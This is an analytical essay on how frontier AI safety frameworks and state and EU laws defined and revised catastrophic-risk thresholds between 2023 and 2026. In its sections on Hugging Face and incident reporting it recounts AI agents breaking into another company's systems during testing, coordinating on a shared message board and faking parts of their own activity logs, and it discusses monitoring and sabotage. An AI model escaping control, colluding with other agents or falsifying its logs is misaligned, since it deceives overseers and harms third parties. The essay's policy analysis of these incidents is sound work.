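Thirteen months after omitting persuasion from its original framework, OpenAI returned to the subject in a second document, written to satisfy new legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit those requirements and includes harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the original framework as still the foundation.

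The imaginary chatbot that agrees with deluded users fits these rules even less well than persuasion did. It harmed 1,000 people, which falls short of OpenAI's "thousands" even if a deeper delusion counts as a grave injury. Even with ten times as many people harmed, it would probably fail OpenAI's last criterion, because the harm builds up over months and the company could remedy it by changing the chatbot. That criterion makes sense for deciding which dangers a company must prepare for in advance, but a harm that the company could fix at any time can continue for years if nobody is assigned to look for it.

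## How the frameworks changed between 2023 and 2026

The frameworks' lists of dangers and thresholds have changed a great deal since the first versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of nine versions in less than three years, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed which dangers they track. This suggests that the first frameworks did not lock in one idea of dangerous AI, because the lists would then have stayed much the same, as the 90-day password rule did.

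| Date | Company | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with safety levels that rise with a model's abilities |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves; added one for AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping governments' weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
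| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security has to stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed the implied promise to pause and the ladder of future safety levels; added sabotage, Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the AI research threshold twice and a weapons threshold once |
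| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced that it was rewriting its framework |

A company may revise a rule because it has learned something, or because obeying the rule has begun to cost money. It may also keep revising the details without changing the basic design.

### Anthropic's early corrections

In its first framework, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and preparation but does not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

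NACA's engineers also dropped their phugoid rule, but only after test flights. Anthropic's log has no record of a comparable test, so it is hard to tell whether the company changed its mind because of new evidence.

Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had not fully kept to the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous.

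The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three and no longer specified the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet predict a model's abilities precisely enough to set such a margin. Both reasons are believable, but the revision left fewer specific requirements that an outsider could show Anthropic had missed.

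### A threshold revised four times

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, which it added in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, and the upper one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. In February 2026 it replaced both with a single threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

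Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI as a whole was improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. In July it revised the threshold again to deal with a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down.

Suppose that AI improves ninefold in a normal year, but a chip shortage would cut this to threefold, which is half the usual pace because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. If AI tools bring the gain back to ninefold, they have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without them. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, though, because progress is no faster than usual. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect self-reinforcing AI progress. It also means that AI could do much of the company's research without crossing the threshold,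 provided it could not replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". The clarifications each answered a real question, and are roughly what one would expect from people trying to measure something without an instrument. However, an AI developer may have to stop selling its model if the measurement is too high.

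### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

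*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version extended it to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made the promise much weaker more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

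Anthropic argued that a careful developer should not have to stop alone. It also gave a reason for the rewrite that matters for any safety procedure. If reaching a threshold forces a company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, its staff have an incentive not to conclude that a model has reached it. Even without lying, they can ask for one more test when the evidence is mixed, or give more weight to reassuring results. English hospitals had a similar problem with counting infections.

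Some evidence suggests that this incentive mattered. Anthropic abolished the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out. In November, the company declared that it had met the new one, which carried no promise to pause. Zinner notes that an earlier version of its share-sale filing had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have become more candid because candour now had fewer consequences. But companies also have a strong reason to disclose this to investors, who can sue if they think a filing misled them, so the declaration is only weak support for the new policy.

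Anthropic also lowered its starting level of protection, a change that has had less attention. The old policy started from a high level, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match it. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic raises only if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

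The two approaches have much the same result if a company knows what its rivals are doing. Usually it doesn't, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The new policy favours the weaker protection when this is uncertain, whereas the old policy would have favoured the stronger.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and say why. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody will follow.

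They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny from the press and perhaps from regulators, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will draw much less. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. They argue that if a company can't stop alone without falling behind its competitors, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

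Williams and Freund's argument for honesty depends on the promise having been hollow, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they report that many people believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. If outsiders believe a promise, it can restrain a company even if its staff have doubts, because breaking it would be embarrassing.

Anthropic later paused new releases without having promised to, as Eadicicco reported. That counts against the view that it dropped the promise so that it would never have to stop. However, the pause does not cover development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable". A pause on releases also does little about sabotage and automated research, two of the dangers in Anthropic's own policy, because they arise mostly inside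 the company.

### Reports and goals in place of limits

Version 3.0 added *Risk Reports* and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap lists public goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

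Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on sabotage as numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that a severe, hidden and pervasive flaw in their goals is "very unlikely". Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is an improvement on a bare statement that the risk is acceptable. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

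The report includes Claude's review of its argument, and Claude is the family of models whose safety is in question. This review may find real mistakes, but it can't replace an independent one. Anthropic's policy says that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the report leaves out information that matters to its conclusion. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic can also ask for one. But in July, Anthropic reduced the number of staff who must see the full report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the information.

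The Roadmap has had some early successes. By April, Anthropic had met a goal to launch ambitious research projects on security, though launching projects is much easier than finishing them. A better example is its goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' findings.

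Anthropic chose these goals and judged its own success, so Williams and Freund say it is still "grading its own homework". The Roadmap will be easier to assess once the company misses a goal it wanted to meet. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals easier merely because it has missed them.

### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document" and published the second version sixteen months later. The new version removed persuasion as a risk category and changed the rule for releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model.

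This change may not be a loosening, because the new ratings describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, and a model with a high rating might be safe to release if the safeguards were reliable. The provision about competitors is harder to defend as a clarification, because it lets a competitor's carelessness affect what OpenAI may do.

The revision also made some things stricter. AI Lab Watch criticized it overall, but thought it handled one risk much better than the old version did: that a model with bad goals could cause harm while OpenAI was using it internally.

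### Hugging Face and Astra

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI said that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Constantin reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High.

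OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored the model's work more closely, and halted only what did not meet the new controls. The framework did not make clear whether such doubt required a full halt, and OpenAI in effect wrote the missing safeguards when it needed them. It had released a version of Astra by November, so it had presumably decided either that the model fell short of Critical or that the safeguards were good enough.

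On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

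The old procedure worked reasonably well for Astra. OpenAI tested the model before release, compared the results with a threshold it had written years earlier, and tightened its controls while it was still unsure. Without a written threshold, staff who wanted to slow down would have had to argue for it from scratch, against colleagues who were trying to finish a product.

OpenAI's framework failed to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, partly because it was designed mainly around the decision to release a model. Models rated High needed safeguards only before deployment, while models rated Critical also needed them during development. But the break-in happened during the testing meant to show how dangerous the models were.

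OpenAI had also not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any procedure that sets the level of protection by estimating the danger has this weakness, because an estimate that is too low also removes the protection that would have limited the damage from the mistake. Boeing's low rating of the danger from a false activation of MCAS similarly allowed the design to rely on one sensor.

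OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models. The monitoring system examines a model's internal activity while the model works and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing needed, which is more than a company would have to add if it only wanted to look responsible. A run that would have taken 50 days on the same chips would take about 60.

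There is some doubt about who will carry out the new rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The missing rewrite

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, but it has described parts of its new approach in separate documents. One of these, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

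OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes protections at three stages. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, the company tests and monitors the models it uses internally, and it guards against misuse after release. These stages include the one at which the July break-in happened.

OpenAI's practice thus seems to have moved ahead of its written rules. Meyer and Rowan described the opposite, worse problem, where the rules look better than the practice. But until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't easily tell which of these practices it has committed to and which it could drop next month.

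### Learning, loosening and the parts that stayed

OpenAI's new monitoring is the clearest case of learning from experience. A specific failure exposed a gap, and the company made an expensive change that addresses it. Anthropic's clarifications of the research threshold also fit this interpretation, since readers had found an ambiguity.

Anthropic's change to its security rules in May 2025 fits the less flattering reading better. It decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. Anthropic argued that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic cited no new evidence, and the argument would have been just as good six weeks earlier, when it published the previous version. The difference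 in May was that the rule was about to apply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards eight days after the change.

The timing of the changes isn't enough to establish why companies made them, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it. The direction of the changes is slightly better evidence. If companies had revised their frameworks only to save money, the rules should have become steadily looser, and they have not. Anthropic added sabotage and new weapons thresholds, and its Risk Reports cover internal models that the public would otherwise know little about. Still, most of what Anthropic added in 2026 requires it to report something or try to do something, while the promise it removed limited what it could build.

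The dispute over persuasion fits neither reading well. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added its threshold for manipulation. Unlike thermometer makers, the companies had no shared test that forced them to settle their disagreement, so each could keep revising its own list without moving closer to the other's.

Much of the design has survived these revisions. The companies still look mainly for sudden, enormous harms and use thresholds of ability to decide when a model needs more protection. The proposal for safety cases could change this, because a developer would have to justify continuing to train a model before any test had shown it to be dangerous. But none of the revisions has given an outsider the final decision. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Under the company's policy, however,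 the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide whether to go ahead.

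## When framework definitions become law

Since January 2026, a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking the law in California. The state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed close copies. The European Union (EU) code of practice also asks companies for a framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around this kind of law.

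Companies have revised their frameworks many times since 2023, but only a legislature can amend a statute. A definition is therefore harder to correct if lawmakers wrote it into the statute than if they left it to the companies.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

California's lawmakers started from what companies were already doing. One of SB 53's opening findings is that the major developers had adopted frameworks "as an industry best practice" but that some reported too little. The bill also drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor that recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

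California's SB 53, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks from models they use only internally. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

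SB 53 fixes very little about thresholds, since each company still chooses its own and can lower one at any time if it explains why. But a company that fails to follow its own framework now violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

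*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the accusation is right, a broken promise that would once have only embarrassed OpenAI could now lead to a fine. The risk of a fine also gives every company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a company can't easily violate a framework under which it "may consider" pausing.

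### Fifty people and a billion dollars

Lawmakers did fix the definition of the harm that a framework has to address. In SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

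1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

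The definition changed as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths. Lawmakers halved that number but narrowed the wording elsewhere. According to a later Assembly analysis, they folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk, added the exemptions, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

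New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the act's original term for the harms it covered with California's "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states require identical frameworks. The act takes effect in January 2027.

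Neither state specifies how likely a catastrophe has to be before a company must hold back a model. If a company estimates that its new model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of that assessment but allows it to release the model unless its own framework forbids release. Like Guide 51, SB 53 defines risk but leaves someone else to decide how much is tolerable.

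### Europe's two lists

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses a much broader term, *systemic risk*. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how developers of those models can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks across the Act's broader categories.

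In the first draft, published in November 2024, the shorter list also included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies might consider. Reporters Without Borders quit the drafting process that month in protest at the industry's influence. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that threats to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that companies had to assess.

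The Act's wording supports the drafters' decision to drop discrimination from the list. A simple program that sorts job applications can also discriminate, so the harm is hardly specific to the most advanced models. But the same wording makes it harder to justify keeping manipulation on the list, because people have manipulated each other for centuries without AI.

The final version kept the four risks but made it compulsory for companies to work through the broader categories and judge whether their models pose a systemic risk in any of them. Because companies make that judgment themselves, the critics won a requirement to look for other risks but not one to act on them. Still, anyone who reads the Code can see that its drafters thought the four risks might not be enough, whereas SB 53 gives no sign that anyone wanted to include discrimination or damage to democracy.

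### Three harms

In one hypothetical case, terrorists use a chatbot's advice to make a chemical weapon and kill 60 people in one attack. In a second, a thousand people in different places kill themselves over a year after long conversations with chatbots. In a third, AI gradually damages elections as voters see more and more false claims and stop believing true ones.

| Harm | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
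|---|---|---|
| One chemical attack that kills 60 | Applies if the model gave expert-level help that was not easy to find elsewhere | Companies must always assess this risk |
| A thousand unconnected suicides | Does not apply, because there is no single incident | Companies must consider it as a risk to public health |
| Slow damage to elections | Does not apply, because nobody dies and no property is lost | Companies must always assess deliberate mass manipulation, and consider the rest |

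The attack fits California's definition only because lawmakers lowered the threshold from 100. It would not have fit if the terrorists had used a truck bomb. Ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons, and the model did not act without oversight, since people planned and carried out the attack.

The suicides come to twenty times California's limit, but SB 53 doesn't cover them. Another California law, passed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reported that other states were considering bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Separate laws are reasonable because the remedies for suicide risk have little in common with security against people trying to make weapons.

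Noticing the deaths is the harder problem. Suppose the chatbots have 100 million users. At ten suicides a year per 100,000 people, which is close to the world average, 10,000 of those users would kill themselves each year anyway. The extra thousand would raise the total by a tenth. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths that AI leads to indirectly, but someone reading the reports one at a time would struggle to tell which deaths the chatbots had caused. Comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots would be more likely to reveal the increase, but none of the three state laws on frontier AI requires such a comparison.

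How the Code treats damage to elections depends largely on whether anyone intends it. A foreign government's use of a model to deceive millions of voters would fit the Code's description of harmful manipulation. If trust erodes because chatbots give careless answers, the company has to consider the risk under the broader category of risks to society as a whole, and may decide that it isn't systemic.

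### An incident that nobody had to report

Lawmakers wanted these laws to produce evidence they could use to write better ones. SB 53 therefore requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report one such incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.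 Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an investigation. They found that around 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving the developer. The findings came out after the official had given the state's view, and only because OpenAI let the investigators in. The investigators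 could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, since reports of minor bugs could overwhelm a small office. But this incident was more serious than a minor bug. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and none of them triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

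California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit may bring out more facts than a reporting form would, but it will take much longer than 15 days.

### Who can change the definitions

When Mission Local asked about the law's limits, a spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Governor of California (2025) had said on signing it that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year.

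The law requires the department to review only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three concern which companies the law covers. The department has no duty to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", and it can only make recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore. The first recommendations are due by January 2027.

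Earlier bills gave officials more power. One version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar provision in the version that the California State Assembly analysed. From 2027, a new state body could have changed which models the law covered. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one criticism of SB 1047 was that its threshold could become outdated, because more efficient training might produce dangerous models with less computing power. That may explain why the yearly review concerns computing power and company size, but the events of 2026 exposed a fault in the definition of an incident.

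New York's law is slightly more flexible. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could probably require more detail in incident reports, but it presumably can't rewrite a definition in the statute. The EU's arrangement is easier to correct. The Commission can change the computing threshold itself, and the Code's drafters can add a fifth risk without an amendment to the AI Act.

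The state laws are harder to correct because they are so similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as effectively a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this and calls it "reverse federalism". Companies save money when one framework satisfies three states, and regulators can compare companies on the same terms. But if California corrects its definition of an incident, New York and Illinois will have to make the same change or the laws will no longer match. The copied password rules were hard to correct for the same reason, since each copy had a different owner.

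Auditors may add to the inertia. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. The lack of such checks is a weakness in the other two states. However, the auditors check compliance, so a company that carefully follows a framework with the wrong list of dangers should pass.

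Technical standards could have a similar effect. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and in Europe a formal standard may eventually take over the Code's role. Committees are slow to write and revise such standards. Some companies, including OpenAI, also keep a separate document for legal compliance. They may have to make each correction in both documents, or may correct only the one that the law doesn't cover.

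The most detailed study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). It argues that lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. It also warns that California's first decisions, such as how much detail to demand in frameworks and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risk "for years to come".

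The study is a guide to carrying out the law, so it offers more advice than proof that the law has made anyone safer. Some of its contributors are also close to the subject, since one now works for the office that receives the incident reports, another for Anthropic, and an adviser for OpenAI. Still, they concede that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case supports this point.

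So far the pressure to correct SB 53 has come from outside its review process. By late August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, Fortune (2026) reported. On 7 December state senators introduced a package of bills that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The bills are not yet law, but they came less than five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is fast compared with the seven years NIST took with passwords.

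### Should governments set the levels?

Governments could go further and define the levels of danger themselves. For example, a regulator might require a developer to protect a model well enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing it if novices using the model in a supervised study can complete most of the steps of making a known pathogen. Every company would then face the same test and the same security requirement.

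Making framework definitions law would help most with competition. A rule that binds every developer removes Anthropic's excuse for not following its strictest recommendations unless its competitors do too, at least within the regulator's territory. A regulator, unlike any single company, could also set a total acceptable risk and divide it among developers, as the Concorde regulators did among possible failures.

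Amodei now argues for much of this. His outline for legislation has five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. It would give the government power to block risky training. Amodei has a stake in such rules because his company, Anthropic, could probably afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival, though the rules would bind Anthropic too.

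*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulation should start with required transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. For example, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research four times in under two years. If California had written the first version into law in 2024, each revision would have required a vote in the legislature.

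That is a reason not to put a threshold in a statute, but a much weaker reason not to let a regulator set one. In aviation, the rule uses only the phrase "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion is in FAA guidance, which the agency can revise. For AI, the legislature could likewise decide which harms count and leave an agency to set and correct the thresholds.

The agency would need to know what happens inside the companies, including in tests of unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to investigate serious incidents and to change reporting requirements by regulation. These powers would be useful even if developers set the thresholds, because without them nobody outside a company can tell whether its thresholds are any good.
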